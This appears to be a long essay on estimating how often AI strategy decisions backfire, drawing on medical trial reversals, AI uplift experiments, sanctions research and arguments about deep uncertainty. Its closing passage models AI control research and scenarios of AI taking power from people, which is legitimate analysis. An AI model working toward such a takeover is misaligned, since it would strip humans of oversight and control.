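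Magnus and Callender advised philosophers to give up "wholesale" arguments about all of science and take up "retail" ones about particular things, such as whether atoms exist. Evidence settled that question without anyone having to work out how often theories about atoms are true. A similar question for AI is whether DeepMind could have raised money without the people who warned about AI, which could be investigated by, for example, asking its early investors. The answer would replace one of the guesses involved in judging whether the warnings did more good than harm, though it wouldn't settle that larger question.

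### Failures without a total

Herrera-Perez and colleagues could calculate a reversal rate in medicine because they also counted the trials in which established practices did well. There is no such count of judgments in the history of AI safety. DiGiovanni chose his examples because they were flips, and *A brief list* is by design a list of ways to do harm. Ten flips would be alarming among 20 judgments but an excellent record among 500. DiGiovanni accepts that people disagree about the induction partly because they have different intuitions about how to extrapolate from past discoveries of this kind.

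Philosophers of science have the same problem when they try to count past successes and failures, and they acknowledged it earlier. Laudan wrote that a proper test would require an extensive search of the historical record, but he offered only a selection of theories. Lewis called for a survey of past theories that included true and false, successful and unsuccessful ones, and said that nothing like it had been attempted. Magnus and Callender doubt that there is a neutral way to count theories, because it is not even clear how many theories of Newtonian mechanics there have been.

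No list of AI strategy decisions compiled without looking for failures seems to exist either, but one would be easier to make than a survey of all science. A researcher could take every AI grant that a funder made in 2015 and 2016, or every recommendation in the strategy papers of those years, and record why people expected each to help. Reviewers could then judge independently whether they still expected it to help. Their answers would be opinions about whether each decision helped or harmed, not measurements, and the reviewers might share the original authors' blind spots. The result would be the share of a known number of decisions on which informed people changed their minds.

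## The case that AI strategy goes wrong less often

The argument from trials depends on the assumption that nothing known pushes the error rate for AI strategy below the rate in trials, but several things might. Researchers may mostly test practices that already look doubtful. People who aim at a good result should reach it more often than people who don't, and strategists can change a plan that is going badly. People who refuse to act without proof also make mistakes.

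### Which practices get a trial

Researchers don't choose practices to test at random. Steven Novella, a neurologist writing for Science-Based Medicine, discusses the 2013 study in which 40% of tests of established practice ended in a reversal. He says that if researchers thought a practice needed a trial, it was probably already in question. He also wonders whether leading journals prefer to publish reversals.

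This kind of selection could make a large difference. Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, 100 of which don't work, and researchers test 60 of those 100 and 190 of the other 900. Of the 250 tested practices, 24% fail, the rate Herrera-Perez and colleagues found, although only 10% of all the practices are useless. But the researchers' doubts must be fairly accurate for this to happen, since a useless practice in this example is almost three times as likely to be tested as a useful one. If their doubts were unrelated to which practices fail, 10% of the tested practices would fail too. Selection can also work the other way. A company with a profitable treatment has little reason to pay for a trial that might show it to be useless, so some bad practices may go untested for decades.

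Ethics narrows the sample further, because researchers are supposed to run a trial only under clinical equipoise, when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. If experts already knew, researchers would knowingly be giving some patients the worse treatment.

If researchers follow this rule, new treatments should beat established ones only about half the time. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) tested this prediction in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*. Because failed trials often go unpublished, they looked for complete series of trials recorded at or before the start. They found four, with 743 trials and 297,744 patients. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones, but few did much better. On average, the new treatments improved each trial's main outcome by about 9% and lowered the risk of death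 by about 5%. The success rate had not changed in half a century, despite advances in biology.

Djulbegovic and colleagues call a success rate near one half good news. New treatments win slightly more often than they lose, probably because researchers know something about the treatments they develop. But reviewers would object to a trial whose result seemed obvious. If researchers could predict the winner with 80% certainty, most doctors and patients would refuse to leave the choice to chance, and the system of trials would probably collapse. The rate therefore reflects which questions reach a trial more than how often doctors are right. Similarly, someone who bets only on evenly matched football games will lose almost half the time, even if they know a lot about football.

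The same filter may have affected the reversal rates. In the 2013 study, reversals were about as common as reaffirmations, which is roughly what we would expect if experts had been unsure about most of the practices. The match could be partly luck, because a null result was enough to count as a reversal.

The 743 trials are less than 1% of all randomized trials. Most were cancer trials, and public bodies funded all of them. In an earlier count of published trials, which Djulbegovic and colleagues also report, the new treatment did better in 56% of trials with government or non-profit sponsors and 74% of those with commercial sponsors. Companies may choose better treatments to test, or may design trials that favour their products and publish the successes.

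The three AI examples look more like the tested practices than the untested ones. Founding a safety-minded AI company, restricting chips and raising public alarm all have well-informed opponents. Many of the people involved are confident, but a community can be divided even when its members are each confident. Few people dispute other judgments, such as that AI companies should stop thieves from copying their most powerful systems. These are more like setting a broken leg, which nobody needs a trial to justify. Counting them would lower the error rate for AI strategy as a whole, but it wouldn't change the odds that founding a new AI company is a mistake.

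Agreement about AI strategy is also weaker evidence than agreement in medicine. Doctors agree about broken legs because they have seen many of them heal. People may agree about AI strategy just because they have read the same arguments.

### Aiming at a good result

An action that someone chose because it should reduce a harm seems likelier to reduce it than an action picked at random, even if the person is a poor judge. How much likelier depends on the correlation, r, between the effects people expect and the effects that actually occur. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, then

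share of judgments with the right sign = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0.1 gives 53%, 0.3 gives 60% and 0.5 gives 67%. Even a weak correlation therefore keeps the share of harmful actions below one half. Getting it down to 22%, the upper figure for medical interventions with a significant harm, would take a correlation of about 0.77, which is a lot to expect of anyone predicting the effects of a new AI company.

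DiGiovanni doubts that we can even say our intuitions about which actions help are positively correlated with the truth when the goal is to improve the whole future. Defenders of intuition argue that because people forecast political events better than chance, similar thinking should give slightly useful guesses about which actions help. DiGiovanni counts this as weak evidence, because forecasters haven't shown that they can judge effects on that scale. On the other side, the possibilities people think of aren't a fair sample of all the possibilities. People may, for example, be more likely to think of the ones they find interesting. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to weigh these considerations against each other. If the correlation might be negative, we can't use intuition even as a weak guide.

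One commenter, Robi Rahman, thought a related part of DiGiovanni's argument was self-defeating, because if we have information about which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that different pieces of information suggest corrections in different directions, and that it is unclear what the overall correction should be. In terms of the formula, someone unsure of the overall correction might think that r lies anywhere between −0.1 and 0.3, so that between 47% and 60% of judgments have the right sign.

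DiGiovanni's reply is more convincing about the distant future than about the next few decades. Some effects of an action are fairly predictable. If chip restrictions work at all, the restricted country gets fewer chips or pays more for them. It is much less clear whether that makes a catastrophe less likely, but that question concerns governments and companies whose behaviour people have some experience predicting. The effect on everyone who will ever live is much further from anything forecasters have been tested on.

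Trying to reduce a danger also makes an action's effects larger, for better or worse. Opening a bakery will hardly affect AI, while founding an AI company might help or harm a great deal. In the earlier bell-curve model, the share of harmful actions depends on the average benefit divided by the spread. If trying to reduce a danger increases both, such actions may do only slightly better than chance.

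Doctors adopted the practices in the reversal counts because they expected them to help patients, so the trial rates already include whatever accuracy comes from trying to do good. AI strategists try to do good too, which is a reasonable argument against the claim that most AI strategies backfire, but not a reason to think that AI strategists do better than doctors.

### Changing course

Few AI strategies consist of a single irreversible decision. The US government has revised its chip controls as companies found ways around them, and the founders of an AI company face new choices with every system they build. A commenter on *What is integral altruism?*, a post about combining effective altruism with other traditions, recommends adaptive management. The ecologist C. S. Holling developed this method in 1978 for systems that nobody fully understands. Managers treat each action partly as an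 experiment. In the passive version, they do what seems best, watch the results and adjust. In the active version, they try several competing approaches at once to learn how the system works, even if they expect some to do worse.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made a broader case for learning by doing in an online exchange with DiGiovanni. He thinks people can reasonably trust some instincts without a detailed model of the consequences. Evolution shaped our instincts for cooperation, such as honesty, and following them should help humanity avoid conflict with itself. DiGiovanni replied that those instincts helped small groups cooperate, which is very different from making the far future better. An instinct for personal survival is easier to trust, because people can see how others fared when they followed it.

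Ngo answered that individuals also have to make unprecedented, one-shot choices. His examples were whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s, how to live in the shadow of the Cold War, and whether to genetically engineer one's children. DiGiovanni wasn't sure these people had good reason to choose as they did, at least if they cared about the very long run. If they did, he saw no reason to credit their instincts, which could hardly have tracked consequences that nobody had experienced.

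Ngo's examples show that a choice can be new without being hopeless. But they don't tell us how often people chose well, and some of the choices had more precedent than they seem to. Someone thinking of emigrating in the 1700s could often read letters from people who had already gone, whereas AI strategists have no accounts of what happens after a safety-minded company wins the race to build advanced AI.

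The two also disagreed about what to learn from the history of AI safety. Ngo accepted that several of the movement's actions had backfired, but said that others had succeeded. He compared the movement to an adolescent gaining experience, and suggested that the lessons might matter more than anything it had done so far. DiGiovanni asked why that was more likely than the damage already done mattering most, or the biggest effects coming from decisions made in the near future by people who still know too little.

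Ngo is probably right that the movement can learn something. People now know that a warning about powerful AI can inspire someone to build it, and they can plan the next campaign with that in mind. But experience doesn't guarantee good judgment. Many environmentalists kept opposing nuclear power long after climate change had become one of their main concerns, although nuclear plants emit very little carbon. They had decades to change their minds, and people working on AI may have much less time.

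Finally, Ngo asked whether a theory of politics as good as 20th-century economics would allow people to found movements like AI safety with some idea of the result. DiGiovanni said no, because founding a movement that makes the far future better is too unlike the cases such a theory would be built on. He may be right about the next thousand years, but his answer seems too strong for nearer goals. A good theory might well predict whether chip restrictions will push a rival government to spend more on its own chipmakers, which is one of the main ways the policy could backfire.

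In the summary of his argument, DiGiovanni also addresses a more general form of Ngo's objection, that people have no precise model of the consequences of ordinary decisions either, yet can presumably still make them sensibly. He answers that a comparison breaks down once it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details, and that attempts to improve the whole future are past that point. It is hard to say where that point lies, and a decision about the next 20 years of chip policy could fall on either side of it.

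Revising a plan can lower the error rate if we judge the plan together with its revisions. Suppose 40% of new AI companies would do harm if they kept to their original plans, but the founders of half of those companies notice in time and undo the damage. Then only 20% do harm. But the founders have to recognize the problem, and the usual signs of success, such as users and funding, could hide it. They also have to be willing to give up something they have spent years building. Some effects will outlast the plan anyway. If a company closes, its rivals will keep the methods they copied from it, and lifting a government's chip controls won't close the foreign factories built in response to them.

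Medicine also allows some revision. If a drug makes a patient ill, a doctor can lower the dose or stop the drug, and trials of the drug usually include such adjustments. AI strategists would do better than medicine here only if they noticed and corrected their mistakes faster than doctors do. They will probably be slower, because their feedback is worse.

### The record of demanding proof

When Edward Jenner began testing a smallpox vaccine in 1796, nobody had proved that vaccination worked. A funder who backed only proven treatments would have turned him away, yet vaccination went on to save hundreds of millions of lives. Most medical research starts with the same problem, because researchers can test a treatment they already have but can't run a trial to show that a research programme will find one.

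The vaccine is a hand-picked success, though. Doctors also bled their patients for centuries on the strength of a plausible theory. And Jenner could test his idea fairly quickly, by exposing a boy he had vaccinated to smallpox and seeing that the boy stayed well. An AI strategy may stay unproven until it is too late to choose another one. Wildeford later regretted having written about "unproven" causes, and said his real concern was whether people approach a cause experimentally and get quick feedback. Most AI strategy would still fail that standard, unlike Jenner's work.

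Wiblin (2015), in *Two observations about 'skeptical vs speculative' effective altruism*, argued that sceptics who demand strong evidence may lack it for their own position. They say that donors will do more good by expanding proven projects than by backing promising but speculative ones. Showing this would require measuring the long-run returns on things like basic science, which would take many people a long time. People who won't believe anything without strong evidence therefore shouldn't be confident in this claim either. Wiblin saw this as a reason for caution rather than a refutation of the sceptics.

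A sceptic in the comments replied that evidence comes in degrees, and that someone can consistently fund speculative projects less often than other people would without ruling them out. They imagined a charity that rolls a 100-sided die and, if it comes up 100, does 101 times as much good as a charity that distributes malaria nets. They would fund it because its expected value is 1.01 times that of the nets. But they wouldn't fund a charity whose 1% chance of success came from a rough calculation with no track record behind it. Nearly all AI strategy judgments rest on rough calculations like this, which may also leave out a chance of serious harm.

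Simple checks can also expose some bad ideas without a trial. The PlayPump was a children's roundabout that pumped water as it turned, and donors paid to install it in African villages. Another commenter noted that it cost four times as much as an ordinary pump and that the villagers hadn't wanted it, so anyone who checked could have rejected it. Some bad AI strategies may be just as easy to spot, such as a plan that depends on a government that has already refused to cooperate.

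Insisting on proof also causes errors that reversal counts rarely include, because the counts mostly cover what doctors did, not what they declined to do. Novella thinks the ideal reversal rate for established practices is probably in the single digits. A rate of zero would suggest that doctors were waiting for too much evidence and leaving useful treatments unused.

In AI strategy, declining to act is wrong whenever acting would have helped. If 40% of some class of actions do harm and the other 60% help, a government that always acts will be wrong 40% of the time, and one that never acts because it is still waiting for proof will be wrong 60% of the time. Waiting could still be the better policy if the harms are much larger than the benefits, but that argument is about the size of the effects, not how often people misjudge whether an action helps or harms.

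Only the way practices are selected for trials gives much reason to expect a lower error rate in AI strategy than the trials suggest, and this argument is weakest for the contested decisions that people most want to judge. Aiming at a good result probably keeps the rate below one half, at least for effects over the next few decades. The ability to change course mainly reduces the harm from mistakes, and it lowers the error rate only when people can tell that a plan is failing. The successes of unproven research reduce neither the harm nor the rate, but they show that waiting for proof can also be a serious mistake.

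## Closer comparisons: AI experiments and one-off policy decisions

There may be better sources for an error rate than medicine. Researchers have run randomized trials on AI itself, which is also the subject of AI strategy. Political scientists have recorded how some large, one-off government decisions turned out, and those decisions share some of AI strategy's difficulties, such as opponents who react.

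### Programmers who expected to save time

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 in which almost everyone predicted the wrong sign. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large projects with publicly available code. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and completed 246 of them. For most tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. The trial measured

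change in time = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative figure means that AI saved time. The programmers forecast a change of −24%. Economists forecast −39% and machine learning experts −38%, although they stood to earn more if they were accurate. The actual change was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore take about 119 minutes with it, when the programmers had expected 76.

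After the trial, the programmers still thought that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They never saw how long the same task would have taken both with and without AI, so using the tools didn't correct their mistake. They did have a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, as the correlation between their forecasts for individual tasks and the actual times was about 0.6. Someone who knows the AI industry well could be just as wrong about how a new company would change it.

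Becker and colleagues warn against generalizing from this setting. The programmers worked on projects they knew well, which averaged over a million lines of code. The AI lacked that familiarity, and the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The trial also provides little evidence about how often experts are wrong. Becker and colleagues cite six earlier studies of AI and programming, all of which found gains. Three of these used artificial tasks, and the others used measures that AI can inflate, such as lines of code, so the new trial may deserve more weight. Still, most of the published evidence supported the experts who predicted a speed-up, and one surprising result among seven studies is much less alarming than the trial would be on its own.

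The effect may also have reversed since then. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI would probably have helped most on these tasks, so METR thinks the true saving is likely to be larger.

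Newer evidence points the same way but doesn't include a controlled comparison of work with and without AI. In a May 2026 METR survey, the typical respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the newest experiment, randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

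So someone who believed throughout 2025 and 2026 that AI speeds up experienced programmers was probably wrong at first and right later. An AI strategy judgment can also become wrong as circumstances change. Chip restrictions might slow a rival while it has no chipmakers of its own but help it once its chipmakers have caught up, so anyone counting errors would have to specify which year's judgment they were assessing.

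### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models now beat experts on many written tests of biology, which has raised fears that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran in the summer of 2025 to test part of this fear. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models with their safety filters off. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that can't reproduce on its own.

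Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). They included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, as well as biosecurity experts and virologists.

| Median forecast of the share who would finish | Internet only | Internet and AI |
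|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, but mainly because they better predicted how badly novices would do. They expected AI to add about 8 percentage points, while the virologists expected about 10, so both groups were wrong about AI's effect by nearly the same amount. The groups were also small, so the ranking is uncertain.

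It is less clear that the forecasters got the direction of the effect wrong. So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them grew the cells, compared with 55% of the others. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Under the rule that produced the medical reversal rates, this trial would count as a failure for AI assistance, even though AI probably helped a little.

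Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who think about AI strategy are always in the second group's position, because they don't get to try the options they didn't choose.

Parry and colleagues then asked how much the result mattered for the larger danger. Before learning the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again afterwards, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters' median estimate would rise only to 0.7%. The trial measured laboratory skills, but forecasters had to use their own judgment to get from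 those skills to the risk of an outbreak, and most of an AI strategy judgment consists of steps like that.

A repeat of the experiment might turn out differently. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the AI models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers.

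### What trials of AI can establish

Both trials measured the effect of particular AI tools on particular people doing particular tasks at one time. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had worked on such studies and found that nearly every one of these specifics causes problems when the results are used for policy.

One difficulty is that the AI can change during the trial. Active Site's AI group received GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week trial and another new model 11 days later. Everyone in the group got them at the same time, so the comparison remained fair, but it no longer measured the effect of a fixed set of models. People may also secretly use AI when they are supposed to work without it or, as METR found, refuse to take part. Researchers also can't recruit real terrorists, so they have to study students instead.

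An even larger problem is that a trial can test only some of the actions people could take. A cybersecurity trial may show that AI doesn't help with one kind of attack, but attackers can choose another. One of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed also complained that people confuse two questions. A trial measures how well people use an AI model now, while a company deciding whether to release it needs to know how well they will use it after several years of practice.

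These are reasons to use the results carefully, but Paskov and colleagues still regard trials as rigorous evidence of cause and effect. A co-author of the Active Site study drew a similar lesson in a post for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four leading AI models came out while it was running. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year, as a check on the quicker tests that companies use before each release. If a trial found a danger, the company could tighten its safeguards. The post acknowledges that this works only when a decision is reversible. That is a serious limit for AI strategy, because if a company had released its model's weights for anyone to download, a trial that exposed a mistake a year later would come too late.

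### Sanctions and coups

Governments have imposed economic sanctions often enough for scholars to count the results. The usual starting point is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, whose 1990 edition covers 115 cases since the First World War. They had no control group, so they read the history of each case and graded it from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted, and again from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two grades and counted a score of 9 or more as a success. A case in which the government got everything it wanted (4) but sanctions made only a minor difference (2) scored 8 and counted as a failure.

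By this method, about a third of the sanctions succeeded. The second grade stands in for a control group, because the scholar must judge what would have happened without the sanctions, and other scholars can judge differently. Robert Pape reexamined the 40 successes in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only five. He thought that force had decided the outcome in 18 of them, and found that the target had never given in in another eight. He classed six more as trade disputes rather than sanctions, and considered three impossible to determine. His success rate was therefore 5 / 115, or 4%, compared with 35% in the original study of the same cases.

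Elliott replied in 1998 that Pape had set the wrong standard, because governments normally combine sanctions with other pressure, and sanctions can help without being enough on their own. Judging sanctions by whether they helped seems fair, and that standard is more useful for AI strategy, since nobody expects chip restrictions alone to make AI safe. But it makes grading harder, because someone has to divide the credit among several causes.

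Selection is also a problem. Daniel Drezner argued in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that sanctions often work as a threat, with the target giving in before they are imposed. If so, the sanctions that governments do impose are the harder cases, much as the practices that researchers test may be the doubtful ones. Governments also impose some sanctions mainly to show disapproval. If they never expected the target to change its behaviour, its refusal doesn't mean that their judgment was wrong.

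The 2007 edition has a category close to chip restrictions, for sanctions meant to weaken another country's military potential. The authors counted nine of the 29 cases in it as successes, or 31%. Success here means that the restrictions achieved their immediate aim, not that the world became safer, which is what supporters of chip restrictions ultimately claim.

Neither the 4% nor the 35% shows how often sanctions backfire, because the remaining cases include both sanctions that did nothing and sanctions that made things worse. Dursun Peksen found in *Better or Worse?* (2009) that governments under sanctions treat their citizens worse on average, with more torture and political imprisonment. That is evidence of harm, but an average can't show what share of sanctions did more harm than good. Estimating that share would also require deciding how much repression to accept in exchange for, say,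 a weaker army.

Attempts to replace a foreign government are another class of large, risky decisions. In a 2016 article for the *Washington Post*, Lindsey O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts during the Cold War. A US-backed government came to power in 26 of them, or 39%. It is fairly easy to establish who came to power, but not what the long-run effects were. The 1953 coup in Iran achieved its aim, but 26 years later a revolution brought a hostile government to power. Historians still disagree about how much the coup contributed to the revolution.

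In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten tried to measure one of the longer-term effects. They compared countries where a foreign power had removed the government with similar countries where none had, a method called matching, to estimate what would have happened without the intervention. On average, they found no significant gain in democracy, even when the intervening power was itself a democracy. But matching only accounts for differences that researchers can measure. If a government chooses a target for a reason that isn't in the data, such as secret reports that the target's government is about to collapse, the comparison will be misleading.

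### Similarity and measurement

The table puts these classes next to the medical trials. The judgments of similarity are rough.

| Class | Similarity to AI strategy | Quality of outcome measurement | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established medical practices | Low: separate patients, no opponents | High | 1,644 trials |
| People using AI for set tasks | Low to moderate: same technology, small stakes | High, while people will still work without AI | At least 15 trials |
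| Economic sanctions | Fairly high: opponents react, little chance to repeat | Low: scholars grade each case | 204 in the 2007 edition |
| Covert regime change | Fairly high: similar, with larger stakes | Good for the immediate aim, poor for later effects | 66 |

Outcomes are mostly harder to measure in the classes that more closely resemble AI strategy. Four classes are too few to prove a pattern, and someone else might rank them differently, but there is good reason to expect one, because the one-off actions, reacting opponents and late effects that make a class similar to AI strategy also make its outcomes hard to measure.

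METR's work on AI speedups shows the same trade-off. How fast an AI company's research is speeding up matters much more for strategy than how long it takes to fix a bug, but nobody can randomly assign whole companies to work without AI. METR instead spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and the view that AI assistance explains about 80% of the current acceleration is tentative. Outsiders can't fully check the result because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,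 to avoid helping its competitors.

The trade-off isn't strict, because chance sometimes provides a comparison that no experimenter could arrange. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied attempts to assassinate national leaders since 1875. Whether a bullet kills or narrowly misses is largely luck, so the leaders who survived serve as a control group for those who died. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt failed. The comparison is almost as good as a randomized trial, even though these were rare, momentous events with opponents on every side.

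Something similar might work for parts of AI strategy. If many state legislatures voted on the same AI safety law, researchers could compare states where it narrowly passed with states where it narrowly failed. Paskov and colleagues also report a suggestion that AI companies let researchers study staged product releases in which some customers have to wait anyway for practical reasons. Such comparisons could show whether a law makes local companies more careful or whether a new model makes its users more productive. They would not measure effects that reach everyone at once, such as a faster race between countries.

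## The case that no rate can be estimated

Researchers can measure the results of a drug trial fairly well, but the past cases that most resemble AI strategy are the hardest to judge. Some people conclude that nobody can estimate how often AI strategy judgments are wrong. They may mean that no past cases are similar enough to learn from, that nobody will ever see the outcomes, or that the evidence doesn't determine which strategies are good bets. Each claim needs its own argument, because one can be true without the others.

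### Events without a reference class

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A forecaster can justify a probability with past frequencies or with a model that people have reason to trust. Astronomers have both for asteroids. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and know enough physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither for AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

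They add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to future ones. Car insurers might get estimates that differ by 20% depending on which drivers they look at, which is good enough for their business. Political events are harder to forecast because it is less clear which past cases to use. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have compared it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Extinction from AI is harder still. If the difference is one of degree, the argument supports giving past cases very little weight, as in the earlier example of heavily discounted medical trials, but not ignoring them.

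The argument does not automatically apply to AI strategy judgments, because these concern the difference an action makes, and people can sometimes tell whether an action raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. A family may not know whether their chance of a house fire is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, but they can still be confident that a smoke alarm makes them safer. Protecting AI companies from thieves may be similar. The size of the risk matters when a measure reduces one danger and increases another, as limiting AI to a few companies might, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts are a stronger objection to judgments about such measures.

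Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about track records applies less well to AI strategy. They compare two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell which is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks for a whole career without anyone noticing. But hardly anyone thinks the chance that an AI strategy backfires is tiny. If one forecaster said 20% and another said 50%, and the truth was 20%, about twenty known outcomes would usually be enough to show who was right, though even twenty are hard to get in AI strategy.

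Narayanan and Kapoor also make a strategy judgment when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. They promise to argue for this in a later essay. One reader asked how they could be confident about that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Part of their answer is that people who want governments to limit freedom have the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for a democracy, but it doesn't show which policy leads to the better outcome. They prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

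### Outcomes that nobody sees

The second claim can be put more exactly, with a method that the economist Charles Manski developed for data with missing outcomes. Suppose researchers know the outcome for a share k of all AI strategy decisions, and a fraction r of those went wrong. If q is the fraction that went wrong among the rest, the overall rate is

rate = kr + (1 − k)q

Nobody knows q, but it must lie between 0 and 1. So

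kr ≤ rate ≤ kr + (1 − k)

If outcomes are known for 10% of decisions and 24% of those went wrong, the overall rate is between 2.4% and 92.4%. If no outcomes are known, it is between 0% and 100%. The width of the range always equals the share of decisions with unknown outcomes, so collecting more cases narrows the range only if outcomes are known for a larger share of them.

The same calculation shows how much the medical figures depend on assumptions. Both ends of the 8 to 22% range for harmful interventions rest on a guess about the 990 interventions without data on harm. Without that guess, the range is 8 to 71%. Nobody believes the upper end, but the reasons for rejecting it come from general knowledge about medicine, not from the data.

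Assumptions can narrow the range for AI strategy too. In the example with 10% of outcomes known, suppose the unseen decisions went wrong at least as often as the others, because nobody corrected them. The range is then 24% to 92.4%. If we assume instead that people do no worse than a coin toss in the unseen cases, it is 2.4% to 47.4%. With both assumptions it is 24% to 47.4%, which looks like a useful finding, although the data are the same as before. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility.

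Even knowing how things turned out isn't enough to know whether an action helped. Suppose 60 of 100 countries pass an AI safety law and 45 of them avoid a serious accident, while 20 of the 40 countries without the law avoid one. That is 75% of the countries with the law and 50% of the others, but nobody saw what would have happened to the 60 countries without the law or to the 40 with it. If all 100 had passed it, between 45 and 85 would have avoided an accident. If none had, between 20 and 80 would have. The law's effect could therefore be anything from 35 more countries having an accident to 65 fewer. Manski showed in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990) that for any yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and always includes zero, so observed outcomes can't establish the sign of an effect without further assumptions.

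Randomization supplies the missing comparison in a trial, but for AI strategy it has to come from an assumption, such as a theory of how rival companies behave. This claim is the most secure of the three because it is a matter of arithmetic. But it rules out only an estimate based on data alone. Someone with good reason to think strategists do better than chance can still conclude that fewer than half of their judgments have the wrong sign.

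### When expected values are ranges

DiGiovanni's claim is more radical. He thinks people who want to do the most good for everyone, everywhere and at all times, can't say whether any action has better expected consequences than any other. His reason is unawareness, meaning that people haven't thought of some possible consequences at all and have thought of others only in outline. "Misaligned AI takes over", for example, covers futures in which the AI leaves people a share of the universe and futures in which it fills the universe with paperclips. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, replaces the usual expected value with a range, constructed as follows.

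1. List the kinds of future you can think of, and add a catch-all for everything else.
2. Imagine more specific versions of each and give every version a value.
3. Keep every assignment of probabilities to these versions that the evidence allows, instead of choosing one.
4. Calculate the action's expected value under each assignment. The results form its range.

One action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every assignment. This can be true even when their ranges of expected value overlap. Just as a person is taller in shoes than barefoot, whatever their height, a chip restriction is better with a pointless burden removed, however uncertain the value of either version.

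His worked example is research on AI control, which aims to stop AI systems from doing damage even if they have harmful goals. In one version, the research makes it less likely that AI takes power from people and more likely that one of three other futures comes about. The two columns differ only in the value assigned to a future run by well-meaning people.

| Future | Change in probability | Value if people do well | Value if people do badly |
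|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes power | −2.0 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent people in control | +1.0 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent people in control | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| Effect on expected value | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

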